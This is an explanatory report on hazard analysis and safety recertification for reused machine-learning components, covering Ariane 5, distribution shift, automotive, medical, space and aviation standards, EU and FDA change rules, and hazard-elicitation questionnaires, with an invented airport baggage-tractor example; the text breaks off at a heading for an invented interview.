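# Documenting hazards in reused machine-learning components for safety recertification

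## Hazards, safety cases and what reuse changes

In safety recertification, a regulator or independent assessor decides again that a system is acceptably safe after a change to one of its parts, its use or its surroundings. The decision is harder when the changed part is a reused machine-learning model, and harder still when its developers never planned for the second use. Before anyone can approve the new system, its engineers have to work out what could go wrong, write it down, and argue from evidence that they have dealt with it.

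In an invented example, a company has trained a pedestrian detector for road cars, a neural network that takes in camera images and marks each person with a box. Most of the training images show streets in daylight, seen from windscreen height. A maker of airport equipment now fits the same detector to a baggage tractor, which tows carts of luggage to aircraft. The tractor brakes automatically when a box appears in its path. Its camera sits lower than the car's, and it often works at night, among people who crouch beside cargo holds or step out from behind carts.

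### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For the invented tractor, one hazard is rolling towards a person with its brakes off. The person may still step aside, so the hazard is not yet an accident. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on a hazard-analysis method, likewise separates the state of the system from the worst-case conditions around it, which together lead to a loss. A cause is anything that helps bring about the hazard, such as a dirty lens, a slow brake valve or a missed detection.

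Failure is a narrower concept than hazard. Ladkin quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines it as the inability of a system or component to perform its intended function "under specified environmental conditions". If nobody specified darkness as a condition for the detector, then missing the baggage handler at midnight is arguably not a failure of the detector, but the handler is in the same danger. Definitions that tie hazards to malfunction exclude such cases. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, had such a definition, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) recommended a broader one. Its example was a driver who trusts an assistance function too much and stops watching the road, even though nothing on the car has malfunctioned.

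A hazard record covers a hazard's cause and effect, the conditions in which it arises, the controls against it, the evidence for those controls and any unresolved issues. Engineers usually call the full set of records a hazard log. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* (2022), staff should never delete an entry, but should close it and mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the reason. This is useful when a component is reused. The road-car team might have closed "person crouching in the vehicle's path in the dark" as not credible, so the tractor team should read the closed entries first.

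A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) adds a limit: the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A fragment of a case for the invented tractor could read like this:

- Claim: at up to 10 km/h on the lit apron, the tractor stops before it reaches a person in its path.
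- Argument: the detector finds the person at a greater distance than the tractor needs for stopping, and the brakes then respond.
- Evidence: night trials with the camera at tractor height, and brake tests with a full load of carts.
- Assumption: the apron lights are on.

The road-car company has a fragment with the same structure, supported by daytime street images. That evidence is still true after the detector is moved to the tractor, but it supports a claim about cars on streets by day, and the tractor needs a different claim.

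The phrase "on the lit apron" in the fragment is part of the operating conditions, the range of places, weather, users and tasks in which the system is meant to work. Standards often call this the operational design domain. The UK Ministry of Defence's list of changes that should lead to a revised safety case includes a new operating environment, a new role for the equipment and use beyond the original design intent, all of which can occur without any change to the hardware.

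A hazard belongs to a system in a setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives the example of a winch. The supplier can foresee that it may trap someone's hands, but has to rely on the buyer's account of the intended use to identify hazards that depend on that use. Leveson and Weiss (2004) argue in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* that engineers can judge a software component safe only by analysing its effects on the system around it. They cite a software error that killed patients treated with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine but had benign effects in the earlier Therac-20.

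### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, came out six weeks later and is still an unusually exact description of how reused code can destroy a system.

Ariane 5 reused the inertial reference system from Ariane 4, including its software, almost unchanged. The system measures the rocket's attitude and motion for the main computer. One of its software routines aligns the measuring platform before launch. The routine's results are meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. More than ten years earlier, engineers on previous Ariane models had wanted to be able to restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more.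 Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The routine calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent and believed that those variables were physically limited or had a large margin. They were right about horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value within range.

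Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a value related to horizontal velocity became too large to convert, which raised an error and shut down the backup unit. The active unit, running identical software, did the same about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, the rocket's angle to the airflow passed 20 degrees, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

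Both units stopped because their specification required them to stop on any exception. The designers had included the second unit as a backup against random hardware faults, but it could not protect against a wrong assumption that both units shared.

Testing could have caught this fault. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so no one tested the unit against it. In the full-system simulations, software models replaced the real units, partly because the team already considered the units fully qualified. Lions accepted the technical reasons for that choice but saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. The board later reran the software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure, which strongly supports its view that a realistic test would have exposed the fault. It also found that the unit's specification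 listed no restrictions on use, and thought that a declared limit would have revealed the mismatch. That is a little less certain, because someone would still have had to compare the limit with the new trajectory.

Leveson and Weiss report similar losses of knowledge elsewhere. According to the developers, the Mars Climate Orbiter team reused software in which a thruster equation included a conversion between imperial and metric units, but no comment pointed this out. A different thruster needed a new equation, and the team left the conversion out. When engineers put aircraft GPS receivers into spacecraft, they found design problems that never show up on flights of minutes or hours, and the suppliers' documentation explained how the software worked but often not why it worked that way. Leveson and Weiss chose these cases because reuse had gone badly, so the cases can't show how often that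 happens.

Engineers use the term software of unknown pedigree (SOUP) for existing software whose development process or safety properties nobody has adequately documented. The software may be perfectly good despite the missing documentation. Engineers typically respond by shielding the safety functions from it, reviewing whatever the supplier can provide and adding their own analysis. Good documentation does not guarantee safety either. The Ariane board praised the programme's documents for their completeness, but found that their volume had hidden the decision about horizontal bias from outside reviewers.

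### What is different about a learned component

The Ariane investigators could identify the instruction that overflowed and the reasoning for leaving it unprotected. A learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, has no comparable instruction or reasoning to examine. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but none of that code specifies what a pedestrian looks like.

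Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete requirements specification for recognising a pedestrian, because people learn such categories partly from examples. Engineers can still write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, and use them to filter out some false detections. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples are the specification for the rest. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image, so safety depends on the assumption that the model will behave sensibly on inputs that lie between the examples.

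Errors can therefore arise with every line of code correct. The training data may have gaps, or an annotator may have drawn a box in the wrong place. The model may also have picked up an accidental pattern: the National Academies describe a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. And training tends to buy accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones, which has an awkward consequence for reuse. A model's overall error rate is an average over conditions,

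overall rate = Σ (share of condition × error rate in that condition),

and the shares come from the setting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pedestrian detector misses 1 per cent of people by day and 10 per cent by night. If 5 per cent of its encounters on the road happen at night, it misses 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 1.5 per cent overall. On a tractor with 60 per cent of its encounters at night, it misses 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10, or 6.4 per cent. The miss rate has more than quadrupled and the model is identical.

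This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The calculation also favours the detector, because it reuses the car's figures of 1 and 10 per cent. Both figures could be worse when the camera is lower and people are crouching, and road tests would not have measured them under those conditions.

### Four kinds of reuse

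Reuse means putting an existing component, with or without retraining, into a system, place or task for which it was not originally assured. It covers four situations, which differ in which parts of the old evidence remain valid.

The simplest kind of reuse to describe is using the same model in a new setting. The model file is identical, so its training records still apply, but earlier measurements of its performance may not. The National Academies give the example of a medical-imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

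When a retrained model is used in the old setting, the component changes while the operating conditions stay the same. An engineer who changes one line of ordinary code can often trace what that line affects, but retraining does not allow this. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different model even from the same data, and that two models that behave alike may differ greatly inside, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Even with a better average score, the new model may miss people whom the old one found.

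A team may also buy a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for the team's own task. Such a model is the machine-learning counterpart of SOUP, but is worse in one respect. If the training examples are the specification, a model bought without its original data comes without its specification. The team can document its own examples thoroughly and still know little about what the model learned before they bought it.

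The last kind is the same model on new hardware or sensors. A camera with a different lens, height or exposure can change the model's input even when the street, weather and people stay the same. A new processor that rounds numbers differently can also change borderline detections. The physical parts that act on the model's output matter too. In a robot-grasping example from the National Academies, the success rate dropped drastically after changes to the scene or the shape of the gripper.

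Real projects mix these. The invented baggage tractor changes both the setting and the camera position. If its maker then fine-tunes the detector on night-time pictures from the apron, the detector will probably find more people there, but the road-car company's test results will be for a model that is no longer on the vehicle.

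## What standards and regulators ask when a learned component is reused or changed

Standards for safety-critical software included ways to accept existing code long before teams wanted to reuse neural networks. A team can requalify the code for its new use, argue from its service record, buy a component that its supplier built for stated assumptions, or isolate the code so that its errors do little harm. Projects often combine these methods. All of them depend on records that suit ordinary code better than learned components.

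### The routes for existing software

Requalification means completing or repeating the verification of existing software until it meets the new project's requirements. *Reuse of existing software* (2011), a handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), sets out the procedure in unusual detail. The aim is to establish as much confidence in reused software as in software written for the project. The team first states what the new system needs from the software and where it will run. For each candidate, it then checks which records exist and how good they are: requirements, design documents, links from requirements to code, tests and their coverage, known defects, and manuals. It also compares the standards used to develop the old software with those of the new project. For each gap, the team plans a task, such as further tests or a change to the surrounding design.

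The results go into a Software Reuse File, which identifies the candidates and their exact versions, gives the reasons for reusing or rejecting each one, and lists corrective actions and their outcomes. ECSS also tells teams to analyse every function of the existing software, including those the new system does not need. It tells them to write requirements that keep the unneeded functions from doing harm, as an alignment routine did when it brought down Ariane 5.

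After a switch to a different processor, the team should not rely on old results about the interface between hardware and software, and should rerun the integration tests. A new compiler, or new settings on the old one, may also invalidate test results. ECSS lets each project set the percentage of altered lines at which reused software counts as new. If documents are missing, engineers can try to reconstruct the design from the source code and the requirements from the user manual. Because this is expensive, the handbook advises teams to consider writing new software instead.

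A proven-in-use argument relies on a component's past service. Under ISO 26262, field data must show that failures which could defeat one of the vehicle's top-level safety requirements are rare enough for the integrity level, a grade of rigour from A to D, with D for the highest risk. The argument also needs enough hours of operation, a precise identification of the component, an account of every change to it, and a comparison of its old and new uses. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, similarly ties the claim to a specific configuration.

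ECSS has a related method, product service history, and treats it with caution. The team needs a problem-reporting system that catches all the faults users meet, but commercial suppliers tend to limit what they publish about bad experiences. The team must also list the parts of the software that never ran in normal operation and plan extra checks for them. Even a good record supports only the claim that the software is dependable, because engineers have to show safety for each system separately. Under these rules, years of daytime driving would add little to the case for using the invented baggage tractor at midnight, and a detector that its maker has just fine-tuned has no service history.

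ISO 26262 also lets a supplier develop a component without a particular vehicle in mind, which the standard calls a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down assumptions about the future vehicle, including the component's safety requirements and the conditions around it, and develops the component to fit them. The company that installs it checks each assumption against the real vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, somebody has to change the component or the vehicle, or show that the mismatch does no harm. Ariane's inertial unit came with no such list of assumptions. This approach is difficult to apply to an existing component because the supplier has to write down the assumptions before development, when a second use may not have occurred to anyone.

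Every route under ISO 26262 starts with an impact analysis, which establishes whether the product is new, modified, or unmodified but in a changed environment. Moving an unmodified component to a new environment is therefore enough to reopen the safety work.

Isolation limits the effects of a component's errors without addressing the quality of the component itself. Partitioning gives each piece of software its own memory and share of processor time, so a fault in one can't corrupt another. The partitioning mechanism must meet the standard for the most critical software it protects, and ECSS suggests testing it by deliberately injecting errors. A wrapper is new code that filters a component's inputs and checks its outputs. A safety bag is an independent computer, built to a different specification, that monitors the main system and can return it to a safe state.

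On the hypothetical tractor, a wrapper could discard a box that floats three metres above the ground, but it could not detect a person the detector had missed. The tractor would need a safety bag with its own way of finding people, such as a laser scanner on the bumper.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, combines requalification with isolation. Its definition of software of unknown provenance (SOUP) includes any generally available software not developed for a medical device, so a pretrained model from a public repository would count as SOUP however well its authors had documented it. The manufacturer has to record the item's name, maker and version. Where a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer also has to specify the functions and performance it needs from the item, list the hardware and software the item requires, and review the supplier's published list of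 known faults. For software in the highest-risk class, it must also identify any segregation between software items that it relies on to control risk.

Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, the manufacturer must reassess whether any software change, including a new version of SOUP (software of unknown provenance), could cause a hazard or interfere with an existing risk control. A 2015 amendment added a route for software already on the market that lacks enough evidence that it was developed to the standard. The manufacturer assesses the risks using reports from the field, lists the missing records, creates those that would reduce risk, and documents why continued use is acceptable.

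### Where the routes presuppose requirements and code

In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 to see which parts would work for a learned component. Their analysis is out of date, because a second edition followed in 2018 and machine learning later got its own specification, but it is still the clearest account of where the older compliance routes fail.

The standard follows the V model of development. On the left side of the V, engineers refine safety requirements into a design and the design into code. On the right, they test each level against its specification. An assessor can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps to control. A training set breaks this chain because it is an incomplete specification. Training does not count as verification either, because it is the process that fits the model to the training data.

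Salay and colleagues found that some traceability links remain. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard. They can also specify what the data should contain, check the data against that specification, and measure how much of the intended range the data covers.

The 2011 edition lists 75 software development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. About 40 per cent of these unit-level techniques do not apply to learned components. The rule against reusing a variable name for different purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a neural network. A code walk-through would need adapting. Tests at the boundaries of the input range apply unchanged, as does fault injection, since engineers can break connections in a network or alter its weights at random. Among the techniques that the standard highly recommends, those that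 apply unchanged are mostly for the lower integrity levels, so the standard gives the least guidance on the components that pose the greatest risk.

That 40 per cent measures how many of the standard's rules have no counterpart in a neural network, not how much safety is lost. A network has no variable names, for example, but that does not make it less safe. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making the implementation easier to understand, and accept other mature techniques that achieve it. They also doubted that better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough at the high integrity levels. For those levels they proposed two measures closely related to the isolation route: redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, or a fixed envelope of safe behaviour within which the learned component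 may choose.

The problem is much the same in aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. For requalification, reverse engineering the code cannot supply the missing links between requirements and code. The assumed-context route works better because a supplier can state where the training images came from. But the supplier may not know which accidental features of those images the model relies on, so its list of assumptions may leave out an important one.

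### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and less settled than a full standard, and its use is voluntary. It covers errors that arise because the model is not good enough for its task, while ISO 26262 continues to cover random hardware faults and conventional design faults.

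*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a camera system that detects road signs. The team must define the input space both by the surroundings in which the vehicle will operate and by technical properties of the images, such as size and resolution. It must trace each safety requirement for the AI system to a reason, justify the choice of technology, and assess any differences between the computer used for development and the one in the vehicle. It must also report the model's shortcomings, and the parts of the input space where they occur, to the engineers of the whole vehicle so that they can compensate.

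The requirements for detecting stop signs start with the vehicle's safety analysis, which sets an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide that by the number of signs the vehicle should encounter over that distance to get an acceptable miss rate per sign. They then work out how many camera frames the model must find a sign in before the vehicle can rely on it, and how far away the sign must be found, given the vehicle's top speed and its braking on a bad road. In Hawkins's example, the model must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and have a probability above 99 per cent per frame of not reporting a sign that isn't there.

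This derivation matters for reuse because almost every number in it describes the vehicle or the road. Suppose, hypothetically, that the analysis allows one missed sign per 1,000 miles. The same model in the same vehicle would then be allowed to miss 0.2 per cent of signs on a route with 500 signs per 1,000 miles, but only 0.05 per cent on a route with 2,000.

A new user also needs to know how the misses are distributed. If "95 per cent of frames" is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it by detecting nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame and missing the twentieth every time. The vehicle has several chances to detect each sign, but this helps only if the misses are spread across the signs.

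For the tractor, the input-space definition would be the most useful document to inherit because it records the model's limits. The processing around the model needs the same scrutiny. Hawkins's system may reject images that are too dark and put the vehicle into a safe state. That filter might halt the tractor all night if it were copied from a car. The use case concerns a newly developed component and covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800, so it is a good guide to the paperwork but does not show whether the paperwork prevents accidents.

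### Rules on change in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a model in advance. Ordinarily, a manufacturer must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a cleared device, or a major change to its intended use. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months could therefore have to file repeatedly. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

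The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, final since December 2024, says a plan should describe the intended modifications, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission, but the manufacturer still has to document it. The guidance is not binding, unlike the statute, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan is again subject to the ordinary rule on new submissions. Under the guidance, changes should keep the device within its intended use, so a plan suits retraining in the old setting but is of little use to a company that wants to use the model for another purpose.

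The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act similarly exempts planned changes. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets those requirements. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

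Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information. Providers and their component suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Those who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A team that reuses a freely published detector may therefore have no legal right to its training records.

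The Act is binding, but these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law. A high-risk system on the market before its date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

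Cars and aircraft are largely outside the Act's direct scope, but their own regulators are to take its requirements into account. The aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper does not include a second proposal in its list of recent work.

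EASA wants evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain. It also wants controls on how people select and label data, configuration control, and monitoring for drift after deployment. Until the drafts become rules, the existing certification rules determine when a change to an aircraft needs approval by classifying it as minor or major according to its effect on airworthiness. Applicants can also consult EASA's concept papers. EASA describes Issue 02, from March 2024, as a set of usable objectives but not definitive guidance, though it may refer to the paper in individual certification projects. Proposed Issue 03 extends the material to more AI techniques and more autonomous systems, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

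EASA lists the frameworks for safety-related aerodrome equipment and ground-handling services among those affected in its terms for the rulemaking task, so the maker of the invented baggage tractor can't assume that these requirements will apply only to aircraft.

Aviation's technical standard for machine learning is late. EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. The target date was the end of 2025 in an older EUROCAE listing, and June 2026 in slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee took public comments on a draft in August and September 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's current page, still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in mid-2027. The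 document's title has changed from a "process standard" to "considerations". DO-178, the long-established standard for airborne software, also calls its contents considerations, so the new title does not necessarily mean that the standard has become weaker.

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles, now in its third edition (2023). It centres on a safety case that an independent assessor reviews. Its chapter on tools, off-the-shelf components and legacy components requires the developer to argue why each reused part is acceptable in the new product. An assessor may also evaluate a component separately, as an element out of context, but the safety case for the whole product must then show that the component's assumptions hold. When the product or its environment changes, the developer analyses the impact and revises the safety case. UL 4600 prescribes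 an argument and leaves the choice of development techniques fairly open. It therefore avoids much of the trouble that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers reassessment | Main record | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Changed product, component or environment | Impact analysis, plus field data or checked assumptions | Voluntary |
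| IEC 62304 (medical software) | Any software change, including a new SOUP version | SOUP identity, requirements and known faults; risk analysis of the change | Voluntary |
| European space handbook | Reuse in a new project; new code, compiler or processor | Software Reuse File | Guidance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | New findings about the model; different execution environment | Input space, safety requirements, known insufficiencies | Voluntary |
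| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Changed product or environment | Revised safety case with impact analysis | Voluntary |
| FDA change control plans | Significant change outside the authorised plan | Planned modifications, protocol, impact assessment | Statute binding, guidance not |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned change that affects compliance; new intended purpose | Technical documentation and new conformity assessment | Binding; high-risk duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
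| NPA 2025-07 (European aviation) | For now, existing rules on minor and major changes | Evidence on data, performance in the declared domain, monitoring | Draft |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (aviation) | Open until publication | Open until publication | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

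## Questionnaires for drawing hazards out of engineers, and how well they work

An impact analysis can only include hazards that the analysts think of. With a reused component, some of the relevant knowledge may never have been written down. An engineer may remember that a colleague tuned a threshold for one particular camera, or may have a vague worry about glare that seemed too slight to report. A hazard questionnaire asks for that knowledge systematically, with questions usually arranged by a taxonomy.

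*Taxonomy-Based Risk Identification* (Carr, Konda and colleagues, 1993) sets out a questionnaire and an interview procedure from project management. Carr, Konda and colleagues developed both at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. The questionnaire targets project risks, meaning anything that could spoil the software, its budget or its schedule, such as unclear requirements, a slow supplier or low morale. Unlike a hazard, a project risk need not put anyone in danger. Only two of the more than 160 numbered questions are specifically about safety. The two concern whether the software has safety requirements and whether it will be difficult to verify that it meets them.

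The method is still useful for identifying hazards because engineers hold back worries about safety for many of the same reasons they hold back worries about schedules.

### Known, unknown and unknowable risks

Carr and colleagues divide risks by whether people are, or could be, aware of them. A known risk is one that at least one person on the project has noticed, perhaps only as an uneasy feeling. An unknown risk is one that people would recognise if they had the right opportunity, cues and information. An unknowable risk is one that nobody could foresee, even in principle.

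The questionnaire addresses known and unknown risks, but not unknowable ones, which no identification method can find. Carr and colleagues assume that technical staff generally know a project's risks but communicate them poorly, partly because many organisations treat any project with a list of risks as being in trouble. On that assumption, asking the staff should find most of the important risks with little effort.

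Reuse weakens the assumption, because the people who know the component may work elsewhere. Everyone on the road-car team might know a fact about the invented pedestrian detector that nobody on the baggage-tractor team has heard. Interviewing only the tractor team, however skilfully, would then not reveal the risk. A questionnaire for a reused component therefore needs respondents from the original developer, or at least written answers from them.

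### How the questions work

The taxonomy has three levels. The top level has three classes, which are product engineering (the technical work), development environment (methods, tools and working relations) and program constraints (contracts, resources and outside parties). The classes contain 13 elements, such as requirements, design, and integration and test, and the elements contain 64 attributes. Design, for example, has attributes for interfaces, performance, hardware constraints and software from outside the project.

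Each attribute has one or more starter questions. For performance, the interviewer asks whether anyone has done a performance analysis. If the answer is yes, the interviewer then asks how confident the team is in the analysis and whether it has a model for tracking performance through design and implementation. If the answer is no, the questionnaire has no scripted probe, but the interviewer must still ask what problems the missing analysis could cause, because the interview rules call for a follow-up to any answer that hints at trouble.

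Some questions also have cues, which are short lists of things an answer might cover. The cues for performance problems include throughput, response time and recovery time. The interviewer reads the cues out only after people have answered freely, because hearing the list first can lead them to think that nothing else is of interest.

The questions are worded neutrally, and respondents don't have to justify a concern or propose a solution. One question is whether staff can raise risks without having a solution. Another is whether it is good politics to give customers or senior managers an optimistic picture. If respondents honestly answered yes to the second, that would be a reason to distrust much of the project's paperwork.

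Interviewers delete questions that do not apply, such as those on subcontractors for a project that has none. They follow the sequence of questions but let the discussion depart from it. Carr and colleagues chose this flexibility because the answers in a fully scripted interview might be less valid, even though the data might be easier to compare between projects. They describe the resulting interview as a form of structured brainstorming.

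### Running the interviews

In the field tests, a lack of real acceptance by project managers and their superiors led to long delays or even cancellation, so the team started by briefing executives on the costs and benefits. The day before the sessions, it trained the interviewers, including some from the client organisation, with a simulated interview and a briefing on the project. The interviewers needed a working knowledge of software and the field of application, but they did not have to be experts or know the project in detail.

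Carr and colleagues settled on four group interviews per project: one each for technical leads, developers, support functions such as testing and quality assurance, and project management. Each group had at most five people, none of whom reported to another member. Interviewers and interviewees could not report to each other either.

Each session lasted two and a half hours, which nearly all participants considered the upper limit. The sessions were often too short to cover the whole questionnaire, so the groups started with different parts of it. Developers began with product engineering, specialists with the development environment, and the project manager with program constraints. The interviews took at most 50 person-hours of the project's time (four sessions of two and a half hours with five people each), not counting briefings.

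After the questions, each group reviewed the issues it had raised. Its members agreed on which element of the taxonomy each issue belonged to, then decided which issues were equivalent and merged them into one statement. Sorting the issues made people clarify what they had meant.

At the end, the team presented all the issues to the participants and left a single written copy with the project manager. The copy did not attribute any issue to a person or interview group. The manager could then separate real risks from misinformation before anyone else saw the list.

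### Adapting the method to hazards

The small peer groups, neutral questions and probes can carry over unchanged. The rule that nobody needs a solution before raising a problem can too, and it is especially valuable in recertification, where an awkward hazard may threaten a delivery date.

The single-copy practice can't be used for recertification, because an assessor needs to see the hazards that engineers considered, including those they rejected. For the same reason, the UK Ministry of Defence forbids deleting hazard-log entries. A safety team can still protect the people it interviews by leaving out their names. The hazard record should then identify the document or test that would confirm the concern, so that the claim does not rest on an anonymous remark.

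Merging issues also needs more care, because two issues with the same effect may look equivalent but have different causes. A dirty lens and a badly chosen threshold can both make a tractor fail to brake, but they require different controls. If the team merges them into "detector misses people", it may fix one cause and mark both issues as closed.

Most of the questions need rewriting. The table pairs topics from the 1993 questionnaire with hazard questions invented for the pedestrian detector.

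| Topic in the 1993 questionnaire | Typical project risk | Possible hazard question for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic assumptions in the design | Late redesign | Which facts about the car does the detector still rely on? |
| Reused software from outside the project | Poor documentation, late delivery | Which functions written for the car still run, and what do they do on the tractor? |
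| Differences between development and target computers | Compiler problems | Do both computers produce the same boxes from the same images? |
| Realistic scenarios and test data | Requirements that nobody can demonstrate | Which postures, clothes and lighting on the apron are missing from the test images? |
| Data rights | Contract disputes | Can the team inspect the training images and the instructions given to annotators? |

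The questionnaire dates from 1993 and has nothing on learned components, but its original topics fit reuse surprisingly well. Its cues for reused software are documentation, performance, functionality, timely delivery and customisation. Its cues for off-the-shelf software include insufficient testing and poor maintenance. It does not cover how the training data relate to the new setting, so engineers who rely on it would have to add that topic themselves.

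### NASA's table of software causes

Engineers can also search for hazards by working through a list of causes. Appendix A of NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022) has a table of potential software causes to consider in a hazard analysis. The table is guidance for spacecraft and their ground systems, but most of it would suit other safety-critical software.

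The table has 268 numbered entries in twelve areas: data, commanding, flight computers, operating systems, programmable logic devices, time management, coding and algorithms, fault management, software processes, human-machine interfaces, security, and "unknown/unknowns". The count overstates the coverage because some entries occur in several areas and a few occur twice in the same one. Software processes has 58 entries and security has 12.

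Several entries concern reuse. Untested off-the-shelf or reused code appears under coding, and inadequate testing of reused or heritage software appears under software processes. Other entries cover unverified commercial software and the failure to assess available bug fixes.

The six entries in the "unknown/unknowns" area are more specific than its name suggests. They include undetected defects, unknown limits of commercial software, extra capabilities in such software, undefined compiler behaviour and investigations still unresolved before flight. None of these is unknowable in Carr and colleagues' sense. A team can ask a supplier about operating limits, and it knows which investigations are open. The entries are better read as topics on which a team should find out how much it knows.

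The list covers the Ariane 5 failure well, with entries for overflow, conversion errors, untested reused code and redundant computers without dissimilar software. But the Ariane engineers already knew about the risk of overflow, so seeing it on a list would not have helped them. Somebody had to ask why they thought the unprotected value would stay small, and whether that reason still applied to the new rocket.

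The gap is wider for learned components, because the table has no entries on training data, unrepresentative images, wrong labels or distribution shift. The closest entries concern bad input, such as a value out of range or a sensor stuck at zero. They don't cover the case where the hypothetical detector may miss a baggage handler at midnight even though the camera works, the picture is sharp and correctly exposed, and every pixel value is valid.

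No later edition has added training data to the table. The download page for NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* still offered Revision B in June 2026. NASA's online handbook reproduces the table in *Software Hazard Causes*, with the same twelve areas and still without training data.

NASA's handbook covers the missing material on a separate page, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*. The page tells projects to document the source, licensing and representativeness of every dataset, set thresholds for detecting drift, and write an AI safety case that covers hazards, mitigations, operating conditions and residual risk. It recommends that, until agency policy changes, projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved the safety case and the risk controls.

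A team could easily miss this advice while searching for hazards. NASA's *Software Safety Audit Checklists* refers auditors to the handbook, and specifically to Appendix A, for generic software hazards. An auditor who went straight to the appendix would find a long list with nothing about data.

NASA's *Determination of Safety-Critical Software* instead lists 28 questions about what the software does in the system, such as whether it determines when a critical action is performed, whether it serves as an interlock against unsafe actions, and whether a common fault could affect several controls. These questions suit a learned component better because engineers can answer them without knowing how the model works inside. Engineers answering them for the invented tractor would quickly establish that the detector determines when to brake, but not which people it fails to detect.

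### An invented interview

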